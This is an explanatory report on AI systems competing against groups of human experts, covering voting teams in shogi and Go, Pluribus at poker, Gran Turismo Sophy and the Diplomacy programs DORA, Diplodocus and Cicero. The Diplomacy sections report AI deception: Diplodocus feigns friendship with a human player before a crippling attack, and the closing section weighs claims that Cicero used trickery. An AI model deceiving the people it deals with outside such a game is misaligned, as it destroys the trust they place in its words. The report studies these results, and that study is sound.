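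Discussion helps a team most when whoever sees a problem with a move can prove it, which is realistic if the move loses a piece. In the opening of a Go game, however, the harm from a bad move may not be clear until a hundred moves later, and a player who correctly dislikes the move may have no line to show the others. The team then has to rely on judgement, and the most confident or respected member may win the argument without being right. Something similar happened to the World on move 54, when the voters trusted an analyst whose advice had usually been good.

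A public vote can also split. If three good moves get 20 per cent each and one bad move gets 40 per cent, the bad move wins even though most voters wanted something better. Five people consulting around a board would notice the split and keep talking. In the 1999 game, one of the World's moves won the vote with only 35 per cent.

Both methods may favour safe moves that few people object to. Carlsen said the World had avoided "the most enterprising options" and kept to normal chess, which resembles the "very balanced" style of AlphaGo's five opponents. Solid play can be enough for a draw in chess. Go is normally scored so that one side must win, and a team that plays solidly but keeps falling slightly behind will lose.

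### How much programs gain by voting

Programs can play thousands of games under identical conditions, so researchers can measure how much pooling their choices improves play. In *Consultation Algorithm for Computer Shogi* (2011), Obata, Sugiyama and colleagues had three shogi programs vote on every move and found that the team played better than any of the three alone.

In *A System-Design Outline of the Distributed-Shogi-System Akara 2010*, Hoki, Yokoyama and colleagues used the same method with four programs and published win rates. One of the four, Gekisashi, was the opponent in every match, and each win rate came from 1,000 games at four seconds per move. Bonanza, the strongest program, won 62 per cent, while YSS and GPS Shogi won only 37 and 36 per cent. Voting together, with Gekisashi as the fourth member, they won 73 per cent, so the two weaker programs had helped to make a team stronger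 than its best member. The improvement over Bonanza alone is worth about 88 Elo points, or somewhere between 55 and 120 allowing for chance.

The resulting system beat Ichiyo Shimizu, one of the top women professionals, in a public game in October 2010, with the consulting team on the computer's side. Adding hardware helped at least as much as adding members to the team. When Hoki and colleagues divided GPS Shogi's search among eight computers, it beat the one-computer version more than 70 per cent of the time, a gain of at least 147 rating points.

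*Multi-agent Team Formation*, by Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe, tested whether a team of different Go programs would play better than a team of copies of the strongest one. Each result came from 1,000 games on a small 9×9 board against Fuego, the strongest of the programs. Voting by different programs improved the win rate against Fuego by up to 17 per cent, and the mixed team did 7 per cent better than a team of Fuego copies. When the researchers removed the database of opening moves, the advantage over the copies was no longer statistically significant.

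They explain the mechanism with an example of five imaginary players and four positions:

| Player | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | right | right |

The best players are right in three positions out of four and the others in only two. But three of the five are right in every position, so a majority vote is always right. A team made up only of copies of player 1 would get position 2 wrong, however many copies voted. The mixed team would also get position 2 wrong if player 2 misjudged it and all three mistaken players chose the same bad move.

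Real programs differ in this way to some extent. Marcolino and colleagues took 100 Go positions and estimated the best move in each by giving Fuego fifty times its usual computing time. Each weaker program had between 17 and 26 positions where it was more likely to find that move than Fuego at normal speed, though the difference was statistically clear in only 6 to 12 of them. Because the estimates came from Fuego itself, the test could not detect mistakes that Fuego makes however long it runs.

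A team can even be made from altered copies of one program. Sato (2013), in *An Analysis of Voting Algorithm in Games*, discusses experiments in which Obata's group added random noise to Bonanza's evaluation of positions. Every noisy version was weaker than the original, yet a team of them beat it by voting. Sato explains that this can happen if noise changes bad choices more easily than good ones. Most of the noisy versions will still choose a move that is clearly best, but a mistake that the original only narrowly preferred may not win a majority. The effect can be small. In a test with the chess program Crafty, researchers took the move of whichever noisy copy rated its own choice most highly, which raised the share of problems solved from 55.6 to 57.1 per cent.

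### Shared blind spots

Pooling cancels errors only if the members make different ones. Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues proved a version of this for large teams in *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*. In their model, each program has a fixed bias in how it ranks the moves in a position, plus some randomness each time it chooses. Copies of one program share the same bias, so adding more of them only averages out the randomness, and the team keeps making mistakes in some fixed share of positions. If the programs' biases are all independent, the team's choices approach perfection as the team grows.

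Jiang and colleagues played teams of up to 25 versions of Fuego, created by changing its settings at random, against the original. The teams fell well short of perfect play. A team of 25 different versions won 57 per cent of its games, compared with 45.9 per cent for 25 copies of a randomly chosen version. The difference is worth about 78 Elo points, but the diverse team was only about 49 points stronger than the original Fuego. The researchers suggest that the gains levelled off because all the versions may have misjudged some of the same positions, and because a single bad move can lose an otherwise well-played game.

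Designers of voting systems therefore add variety. Hidaka, Ota and colleagues, whose 2026 shogi system runs on 30 iPhones, gave the voting programs different fine-tuned models and added noise to their choices.

Human experts share blind spots too. In the example of the five professionals, suppose that 5 per cent of the time the whole team misjudges the move for the same reason, perhaps because they all learned the same principle. Discussion then can't reduce the error rate below 5 per cent. This probably mattered in Wuzhen, where the five players had grown up in the same tradition and faced a program that often departed from it. Shi Yue described games that AlphaGo had played against itself as "like nothing I've ever seen before". Four colleagues with the same training could catch his oversights but were less likely to correct ideas they all held.

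### Gains from consulting compared with the engines' lead

In the shogi and Go experiments, voting made teams about 50 to 90 Elo points stronger than the best single program. Stockfish's lead over the best humans is roughly ten times that gain or more. Even on the cautious estimate of that lead, if a team of players at Carlsen's peak strength gained 88 points by consulting, its expected score against Stockfish would rise only from about 0.9 to 1.5 points in a hundred games.

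These figures come from programs that could only vote, and people who explain their reasons to each other may gain more. Tired or hurried humans also make more simple blunders for their teammates to catch. But even a gain of 400 points, more than four times the largest in these experiments, would raise the expected score to only about 8%. Consulting could decide a match against a program slightly better than the best human, but chess engines passed that level long ago.

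A team with its own engine, by contrast, can start out level with its opponent by playing the engine's moves, and its human members may be able to improve on those moves. In experiments that began in 1985, Ingo Althöfer had a weak human player choose between the moves suggested by two stronger chess programs, and Sato reports that the combination played better than either program alone. The human could affect the choice of move only when the programs disagreed.

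## Matches against experts at one table

In 2019, Pluribus played poker against five professionals who were each trying to win for themselves. This made them separate opponents, whereas five professionals who discuss every move are in effect one. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built the program at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, and it is still the main evidence that an AI can beat several experts in one game. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Sandholm had never imagined reaching this point in his lifetime.

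The game was six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker. Each player gets two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the rest of the table. Each hand has up to four rounds of betting, and on each turn a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet) or raise. Before the betting starts, two players, called the small blind and the big blind, have to put in $50 and $100 respectively. In the experiments, everyone started each hand with $10,000 in chips, so nobody could build up a lead that made later hands easier.

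### Shrinking the game

This game has far too many situations for a computer to plan for each one, so Brown and Sandholm simplified it. A player may bet any whole number of dollars from $100 to $10,000, but betting $201 instead of $200 makes almost no difference. Pluribus therefore chose from between 1 and 14 bet sizes, depending on the situation. Its opponents could still bet any allowed amount. If someone bet $150 when Pluribus had prepared only for $100 and $200, it usually calculated a new response during the hand.

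Brown and Sandholm also grouped similar cards. The last betting round has about 2.4 billion strategically different combinations of private and shared cards. For the strategy Pluribus prepared in advance, they sorted these into 200 groups and treated every combination in a group identically. For example, a ten-high straight might share a group with a nine-high straight. Such grouping can hide small differences that matter against experts, so during live play Pluribus used it only for later betting rounds, never for the one in progress.

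### Learning from regret

Pluribus learned its basic strategy by self-play, using a method called Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation. It started with random moves and used no records of human games. The program plays a practice hand with its current strategy in all six seats, then goes back over one player's decisions. At each decision, it works out what the other actions would have earned, which it can do because it has the strategies of all six players.

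The regret for an action is the amount it would have earned minus what the player's current strategy earns on average. The program adds up each action's regrets from all the practice hands. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring actions whose total is negative.

Suppose a player has already put $100 in the pot and folds, calls and raises equally often. The table shows that decision over two practice hands.

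| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hand: value of each action | −$100 | $200 | $500 |
| Regret, compared with an average of $200 | −300 | 0 | 300 |
| Second hand: value of each action | −$100 | $200 | −$400 |
| Regret, compared with an average of −$400 | 300 | 600 | 0 |
| Total regret | 0 | 600 | 300 |

After the first hand, only raising has a positive total, so the player always raises in the second hand and loses $400. The totals are now 600 for calling and 300 for raising, so the player will call two-thirds of the time and raise one-third. Over an enormous number of practice hands, these probabilities settle into a strong strategy.

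In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies used in training approaches a Nash equilibrium. With six players this is not guaranteed, and playing an equilibrium strategy would not protect the program from losing anyway. The method still learns to drop actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do. Its average result in training also approaches that of the best single strategy in hindsight, but this guarantee covers only play against copies of itself, not against other opponents.

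Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who was not involved in the project, told Scientific American that such techniques already worked pretty well with three players. Only a match could show whether they would reach the top professional level.

Brown and Sandholm sped up training by giving less weight to the early, nearly random hands and by skipping actions with very negative regret in 95 per cent of training rounds. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. The group's earlier two-player program, Libratus, needed around 15 million core hours, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019).

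### Searching during play

The precomputed strategy, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint, is detailed enough to use for most of the first betting round. From the second round on, Pluribus searches for a better strategy for the hand in progress.

Looking some moves ahead and then putting a number on the position reached, as a chess program does, does not work in poker. Brown and Sandholm explain why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice secret. If the first player's search assumes that the opponent will choose at random, Rock, Paper and Scissors all appear to be worth zero, so the search might settle on Rock every time. An opponent who noticed could switch to Paper and win.

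Pluribus avoids this by letting the players in its search change how they play. Where the search stops looking ahead, each player still in the hand, including Pluribus, can choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. To make the folding version, the program multiplies every probability of folding by five and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A 20 per cent chance of folding becomes about 56 per cent. A predictable plan like always choosing Rock scores badly in this search, because the simulated opponents can switch to a strategy that exploits it.

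The search has to stop early in the first betting round, and also in the second if more than two players began it. Otherwise it runs to the end of the hand. According to Brown and Sandholm, stopping early was the most important improvement and probably cut the computing and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

The program also has to avoid revealing its cards through its bets. If it bet only when it had the best possible hand, its opponents would fold whenever it bet. It calculates what it would do with every pair of cards it could hold, balances its strategy across all of them, and only then acts on the pair it has.

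When Pluribus searches for a move, it estimates what cards the others hold as if they had been playing its own strategy. Brown and Sandholm call this kind of search "unsafe" because it has no theoretical guarantee and can produce strategies that are easy to exploit. Pluribus also never adapts to a particular opponent, and in some multiplayer games no fixed strategy is safe. Its success therefore depended on how people play six-player poker.

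During play, the program ran on two ordinary processors. When it played against copies of itself, it took about 20 seconds per hand, roughly twice as fast as professionals.

### The two experiments

In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played five professionals at a time. Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won at least $1 million at poker, played 10,000 hands over 12 days. They typically played four tables at once, at about 180 hands an hour, and had no time limit on decisions.

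Each professional kept the same alias throughout, so players could learn how "MrPink" tended to bet without knowing who MrPink was. The researchers did not disguise Pluribus.

Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (48 mbb/game), or $4.80 per hand with a $100 big blind. The standard error, which measures how much chance typically shifts such an average, was 25 mbb/game. Brown and Sandholm reported a one-tailed p-value of 0.028, meaning that a player who only breaks even in the long run would do at least this well 2.8 per cent of the time.

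In the other experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, both winners of several major titles, each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Pluribus beat them by an average of 32 mbb/game, with a standard error of 15 and a p-value of 0.014. It was ahead of Elias by 40 and of Ferguson by 25, though the result against Ferguson alone was not statistically significant. Ferguson received a $2,000 bonus for doing better than Elias, but the gap between them was about half its standard error and could easily have been luck.

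The copies of Pluribus did not know who their opponents were, so they could not deliberately work together against the human. This experiment supports the claim that Pluribus is very strong, but only the first experiment tested it against a table of experts.

Pluribus made "donk bets" far more often than the professionals, most of whom avoid them. A player makes a donk bet by opening the betting in a round after ending the previous round with a call. Elias told Carnegie Mellon University that Pluribus's main strength was mixing its actions at random. He said people also try to do this but can't do it consistently.

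### How AIVAT removes luck

The winnings in both experiments are estimates from AIVAT, a method that tries to remove luck from the results, rather than the chips that actually changed hands. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) illustrates why this is useful with a 2015 match in which four professionals beat the two-player program Claudico by more than 90 mbb/game over 80,000 hands. Professionals consider that margin huge, yet it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

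AIVAT makes a correction each time luck affects a hand. Suppose Pluribus has a 20 per cent chance of getting the card it needs to win a large pot. An estimate made in advance values its position at $900 if the card comes and −$100 if it doesn't, so the position is worth $100 on average before the card. AIVAT subtracts $800 from Pluribus's result for good luck if the card comes, and adds $200 for bad luck if it doesn't. The corrections average zero, because 20 per cent of −$800 and 80 per cent of $200 cancel out.

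The corrections would still cancel out on average if the estimates were wrong. If the lucky card were valued at $500 instead of $900, the corrections would be −$480 and +$120, which also average zero when weighted by their probabilities. Poor estimates remove less of the luck but do not favour either side.

The method treats the program's own random choices in the same way. If Pluribus's strategy is to bluff half the time, AIVAT can correct for whether it bluffed in a given hand. It also averages over the other private cards Pluribus could have held, since the opponents could not see its cards and would have acted the same way. These corrections require knowing the probability of each action the program might have taken. Nobody knows these probabilities for a human player, so the method cannot remove the luck in the humans' decisions.

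Burch and colleagues found that AIVAT could reduce the number of hands needed in two-player poker by more than a factor of ten.

### Did Pluribus really win?

The usual two-sided 95 per cent interval for Pluribus's win rate in the main experiment runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/game, which just includes zero. A one-tailed test is a reasonable way to check whether the program makes a profit, but the result passed the usual threshold on that test only by a small margin.

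The professionals played 13 hands beyond the planned 10,000, which Brown and Sandholm left out of the analysis. Including these 13 hands would have raised the AI's win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/game. If the standard error stayed about the same, the two-sided confidence interval would then have excluded zero.

The experiment with five copies of Pluribus gives firmer support, with an interval of roughly 3 to 62 mbb/game. Weighting the two experiments equally gives a combined one-tailed p-value of about 0.002. If the luck adjustment was sound, Pluribus was therefore probably better than the professionals.

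Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, analysed the hands that Brown and Sandholm had released from the main experiment. Without the adjustment, Pluribus lost 70 mbb/game, with a standard error of 88. That is $7 per hand, or about $70,000 in chips over the experiment.

The researchers described the match very differently. Facebook AI announced that if each chip had been worth a dollar, Pluribus would have won about $5 per hand and $1,000 an hour. Brown told Scientific American that it was "making a lot of money" when it sat down with humans. These statements are true of the adjusted estimate, but before the adjustment, Pluribus lost chips over the 10,000 hands.

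The raw loss is weak evidence that Pluribus was worse than the professionals. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about −240 to 100 mbb/game, which easily includes the adjusted figure of 48. Bad luck could plausibly explain the gap between the two figures. If the luck that AIVAT removed was unrelated to the noise that remained, that luck had a standard error of about 84 mbb/game, and Pluribus would have been at least this unlucky about one time in twelve. Establishing a win of 48 mbb/game from raw chips alone would have taken about 90,000 hands, or more than three months of play at the same pace.

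The adjustment itself is harder to check. Pluribus's action probabilities are not public, so Kim and Sandholm could not repeat the AIVAT calculation. They instead tried several methods that correct only for the cards, and got estimates from −98 to about zero, with standard errors of 74 to 99. These estimates are too imprecise to establish a win or a loss. The public hand histories are therefore consistent with Pluribus being the better player but do not prove it.

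Kim and Sandholm also showed how such adjustments can go wrong. They chose the value estimates after seeing the hands, and could then "prove" that each of the 14 players had both won and lost. The corrections average zero only if the estimates were fixed before anyone looked at the data. Kim and Sandholm say that the 2019 results were correct and that they know of no study that broke this rule, but Sandholm is an author of both papers, so this is not independent confirmation.

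### What the professionals were not trying to do

The main experiment compared Pluribus with the professionals as a group. If it won 48 mbb/game, the five humans at the table lost an average of about 10 each, and the best of them may have been winning. Brown and Sandholm could not establish any individual's win rate with statistical significance. *SpinGPT* (2025), a paper on another poker program, notes that one top professional finished roughly even. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that Pluribus was better than the average of 13 elite players than that it was better than every one of them.

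The experiment did not test how Pluribus would do against a coalition. The players did not know who else was taking part, and the researchers asked them not to collude, which the rules of poker also forbid. They also had little reason to single out Pluribus. Each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand from a fixed pool of $50,000, depending on their own adjusted results, and the researchers cancelled out Pluribus's winnings or losses when they divided the pool. A professional therefore gained as much by taking chips from another professional as by taking them from the program.

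The professionals had some chance to look for weaknesses, since they played against the same fixed strategy for 12 days. Brown and Sandholm point to the program's fairly steady results as a sign that nobody found one. But each half of the experiment would have had a standard error of about 35 mbb/game, so Pluribus's win rate could have fallen from 70 to 25 mbb/game between the first half and the second without the decline being statistically significant.

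Even with six players at the table, many hold'em hands come down to two after the first round of betting, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a paper about the bluffing game Liar's Poker, points out. It is therefore unclear how well these programs would play a game in which everyone stays in until the end. The early folding fits MacQueen and Wright's suggestion that self-play succeeds at poker because the game resembles a set of two-player contests.

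### Multiplayer poker since 2019

No purpose-built program appears to have played a full table of top professionals in a public match since Pluribus did in 2019. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, still gives Pluribus as its example of success at multiplayer poker. Kim and Sandholm tested their new methods in 2026 on the same 10,000 hands from the 2019 match.

The researchers best placed to continue this work moved on. Brown told Scientific American that multiplayer poker was "the final milestone" and that his group would stop working on the game. The team published an outline of the algorithm but not the code, because it feared that cheats would use the program in online games. Sandholm's companies hold exclusive licences to much of the underlying technology, so any further progress they make may not be public.

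Theorists have kept studying games with three or more players, including in the work on collusion and self-play described earlier, but *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) found that poker programs dealt almost exclusively with two-player games. *PokerGPT* (2024), which tried a language model instead, said that Pluribus's approach needed a lot of computing and memory, and called more efficient algorithms an open problem. Pluribus cost only $144 to train, but in live play it could still search for up to 33 seconds before each decision.

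The lack of a rematch matters because the original result was close to the threshold. A match of 40,000 hands scored with AIVAT would halve the standard error, which could settle the question for a program with the same win rate, but nobody seems to have run one.

### Four cars against four drivers

Car racing also puts several experts in one contest. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sony AI trained Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that has beaten some of the best players of the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Four copies of Sophy raced as a team against four of the world's best drivers in the game, so Sophy was never outnumbered, unlike Pluribus in its main experiment.

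Each match had three races with different cars and tracks. The eight finishers earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for their team, and the last race counted double. On 2 July 2021 the humans won 86–70. In the rematch on 21 October, Sophy won 104–52 and took first and second place in all three races.

In July, on the same day it lost the team match, Sophy beat three other top drivers in time trials, in which each car drives alone. Its best laps were 0.2 to 1.8 seconds faster than theirs. It lost the team match because racing in traffic also requires a driver to pass, defend and avoid collisions.

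Between the two matches, Wurman and colleagues improved the program's training, enlarged its neural network, adjusted its rewards and the information it received, and gave it a better mix of practice opponents. Because they made these changes together, it is impossible to tell from the scores which one mattered most. In their separate tests, the program did worse without a reward for passing or without practice in specially chosen racing situations.

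Practising only against copies of itself did not prepare Sophy well enough to race humans. A human may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would before a difficult corner, and a Sophy trained this way may then run into the back of the human's car and get a penalty. In racing, unlike in chess, an opponent's mistake can hurt both players. Wurman and colleagues therefore added older versions of Sophy and the game's slower built-in drivers to the practice opponents.

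The rules on fair driving were difficult to turn into rewards. Human stewards judge each collision, and a penalised driver must slow to 100 km/h in certain parts of the track. When the researchers tried to penalise Sophy only for collisions that were its fault, stewards and test drivers found it much too aggressive. For the final races, they penalised it for every collision, whoever caused it, with extra penalties for the worst kinds. Even so, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact in the last race of the October match, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

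Sophy won a contest in which stewards limited how much the drivers could hurt each other. The victory doesn't show how Sophy would do if drivers could ram rivals off the track without punishment, or if four humans agreed to sacrifice one car to block the leader.

Sophy also had some advantages unrelated to tactics. In the *Peer Review File*, referees of the paper's first version noted that Sophy could react instantly, whereas even fast humans need about a quarter of a second. It also received the exact positions of cars that a human driver could not always see. One referee added that on two of the three tracks Sophy was so fast that it needed little skill at passing, since it could stay in front once it got there. Scientific American reports that Sony AI trained separate versions of Sophy, each for one type of car on one track.

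Sophy's strategy was weaker than its driving. It tended to pass at the first opportunity on a straight, even when this left the other driver enough room to pass it back. It would also fight to overtake a car that was about to slow down for a penalty, when a human might have waited and passed easily.

Copies of Sophy could get in each other's way. The same referee noticed that in one race three Sophy cars running close together fell behind the rest, apparently because the program's rewards encouraged overtaking within a short stretch of track. The referee wrote that an experienced driver would have followed the car in front and caught up with the pack before trying to pass.

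## Diplomacy, where opponents may form alliances

Pluribus's opponents had to play individually. In the board game Diplomacy, players can unite against a rival, and often do when someone is close to winning.

Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and gains or loses units along with centres. A player wins by holding 18 centres, a majority.

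All units are equally strong, so an army that attacks another on its own fails. The attack succeeds if a second unit supports it and nobody supports the defender. The supporting unit can belong to another player, but its order has to name the exact move it supports. A player with three or four units and several borders to guard can rarely advance far without another player's support.

Before each turn, the players negotiate in private. They then write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. Promises are not binding, so Austria can offer to support an Italian attack and invade Italy instead. Italy would find out only when the orders are revealed, too late to change its own.

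Games between experienced players often end in a draw, because players join forces to stop anyone from reaching 18 centres. The usual scoring system in this research then squares each player's number of centres and divides it by the sum of all the squares. Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would score 61, 24 and 15 per cent. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each, the benchmark for the scores below.

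Diplomacy is zero-sum, like poker, because the scores always add up to 100 per cent, but two players can gain more by helping each other in Diplomacy than in poker. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, 2022) suggests that self-play may have been enough for six-player poker because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

### Self-play and the wrong conventions

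Facebook AI, later Meta AI, built DORA, Diplodocus and Cicero, the three best-known Diplomacy programs. Anton Bakhtin is the first named author of the paper on each, and Noam Brown, who co-built Pluribus, worked on all three.

DORA plays "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players may not talk and can signal only through their orders. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it learned by self-play from the rules alone. A player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders on a turn, far too many to examine, so one neural network proposed promising orders and another estimated the value of the resulting positions. A regret-based method like the one in Pluribus then looked for an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders, and both networks learned from the result.

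In France against Austria, a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It scored 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after an adjustment for luck. It was still far from an exact equilibrium, because programs trained only to beat it won about 86 per cent of their games against its strongest version.

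In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one copy of a program at a table with six copies of another. Most of the other programs had learned from people. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, which learned to imitate the play in more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot starts from a similar imitation of human play and searches one turn ahead for a better move. HumanDNVI-NPU used much the same self-play as DORA, but it started from human games and kept choosing among orders proposed by a network trained on human play. The table gives the average score of the single program.

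| Single program | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

DORA scored less than an equal share against six SearchBots, and less than half of what SearchBot scored against six DipNets. But every other program did terribly when it played alone against six DORAs, so DORA was not simply a weak program.

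The researchers attribute this to differences between the conventions DORA had learned for working together and those of human players. Suppose two allies each have an army next to an enemy province. One army must attack while the other supports it, and it doesn't matter which. Human players might always attack with the eastern army, while DORA learned in self-play to attack with the western one. If DORA commands the eastern army and a human-like player the western, each will support an attack that the other never makes. The sellers in the Lemonade Stand Game face the same problem.

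Even two versions of DORA could be incompatible in this way. The researchers trained the program a second time from a different random start, and a single copy from one run scored only 3 to 8 per cent against six copies from the other.

### Staying close to human play

The remedy is to reward a program for scoring well but charge it for departing from human habits. The researchers first train a network to imitate human games, which gives a probability τ(a) that a person would choose action a in a given position. When the program plans a turn, it assumes that each player maximises

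expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the set of probabilities with which the player chooses its actions, D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far they are from the human ones, and λ is the price of being different. If Q(a) is the expected score from action a, the best choice is to play each action with probability

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose the eastern attack 90 per cent of the time and the western attack 10 per cent. If both are worth the same, the exponential factors cancel and the program chooses them in the same proportions. If the western attack is worth 10 percentage points more, the program chooses it 23 per cent of the time when λ is 0.1, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time when λ is 0.01. A low λ therefore lets the program drop a human habit that loses it points, while still following conventions that don't affect its score.

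*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diplodocus, which uses this method in training and during play. Because some people play more conventionally than others, it treats each player's λ as uncertain. It chooses its own orders with a very low λ, except on the opening turn. In effect, it models the others as playing roughly like humans and searches for the best response.

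The researchers tested two versions, together with DORA and one other program, in a tournament with 62 human participants and no talking. Each of the 200 games had one program and six people, and each program played 50 games. The rankings cover the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five games, and use a form of Elo rating that allows for the strength of the opposition and the power each player was given. Some of the results were:

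| Participant | Rank | Average score (± one standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| Human | 5 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus clearly scored more than an equal share. As the researchers acknowledge, it is uncertain whether they were better than the best humans. Diplodocus-High's five-point lead over the person who played 57 games is about the size of its standard error. DORA's 13 per cent is close to the average participant's score, so self-play from scratch had produced a mediocre player by human standards.

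Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "Exceptional", while another called it "Very weak". One expert said that DORA tended to attack too many players without considering that they would turn against it.

Diplodocus could also win and betray trust without sending any messages. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describing a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres. It then built two fleets, which he took as a sign that it wanted to work with him, and repeatedly supported Austrian units that did not need support. When Zijlstra started to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed,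 Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

### How Cicero combined planning with talk

Cicero played the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary English. It used a language model to write messages and a separate planner to choose moves. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it on 40,408 online games containing nearly 13 million messages.

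On each turn, the planner predicted every other player's moves. It started from a model of how humans act given the position and the preceding conversation, then shifted each prediction towards moves that would benefit that player, balancing human habit against score in the same way as Diplodocus. If someone promised to retreat but would gain a lot by attacking, this shift raised the predicted probability of an attack, even though the planner did not directly judge whether the message was a lie.

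The planner then chose a good set of orders for Cicero. It also picked the orders that would be best for Cicero if the other player gave them, considering only those that seemed likely or beneficial to that player. The language model received both sets of orders, together called an intent, and wrote a message to fit them. If the intent was for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with Italy's support, the model might write a message asking Italy for that support.

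Finally, filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or would probably hurt Cicero's position, for example by revealing an attack to its victim. Cicero restarted its planning whenever it sent or received a message, and played its latest plan when time ran out.

The paper illustrates this with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England and proposes a truce. If England accepts, the planner estimates an 85 per cent chance that England will retreat, and Cicero begins to pull back. If England replies that it can't trust France, the planner estimates about a 90 per cent chance that England will attack, and Cicero keeps its defences up. If England accepts only on condition that France gives up two important positions, Cicero withdraws its fleet but leaves its armies in place.

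Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 different people in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who had played at least five games.

Bakhtin and colleagues emphasise that Cicero scored more than twice the human average of 12.4 per cent. This comparison makes the result sound a little better than it is, because Cicero's own success lowered the human average. Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent, which left the other six players 74.2 per cent, or 12.4 per cent each. An equal share would be 14.3 per cent, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that. This is still a very good result in a game where several opponents could have combined to stop Cicero.

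### Tactics or persuasion?

Cicero could have won because it negotiated well or because it moved its units well. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this, first with 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other. Only three copies in each game could send messages. Depending on the game, these were normal messages, messages containing only information about moves, or random messages from old games.

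The type of message made almost no difference. The best type added only 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9), whereas playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8. However, copies of Cicero already predict that the others will play much as they do, so messages may matter less among them than among a group of strangers.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with people recruited from Diplomacy forums. Each game had two to four humans, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the 24, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. If differences between the powers are ignored, chance would produce 20 or more wins only about 1 per cent of the time. The humans also played France, the easiest power, more often than any other. Cicero therefore probably had the stronger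 tactics.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked the humans to enter their planned moves before negotiating, then checked whether they switched to a move another player had suggested. Humans persuaded other humans in 21.1 per cent of their attempts, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9 per cent of its attempts.

Some of this gap may arise because Cicero's planner tends to suggest moves that the other player is already likely to make, and a player who would have made the move anyway does not count as persuaded. The humans also knew that bots were playing and may have listened to them less. Even so, the results contain no evidence that Cicero was exceptionally persuasive.

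Diplodocus's score also suggests that tactics mattered most. It scored 26 to 27 per cent without talking, almost the same as Cicero did with talking, though against different people. Cicero still needed to talk, because a player who never answers messages will have trouble finding allies when everyone else is making deals. It probably communicated well enough to stay in the negotiations, then won through planning.

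### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that the planner controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". But The Washington Post called Cicero "adept at negotiation and trickery", as Wongkamjan and colleagues note.

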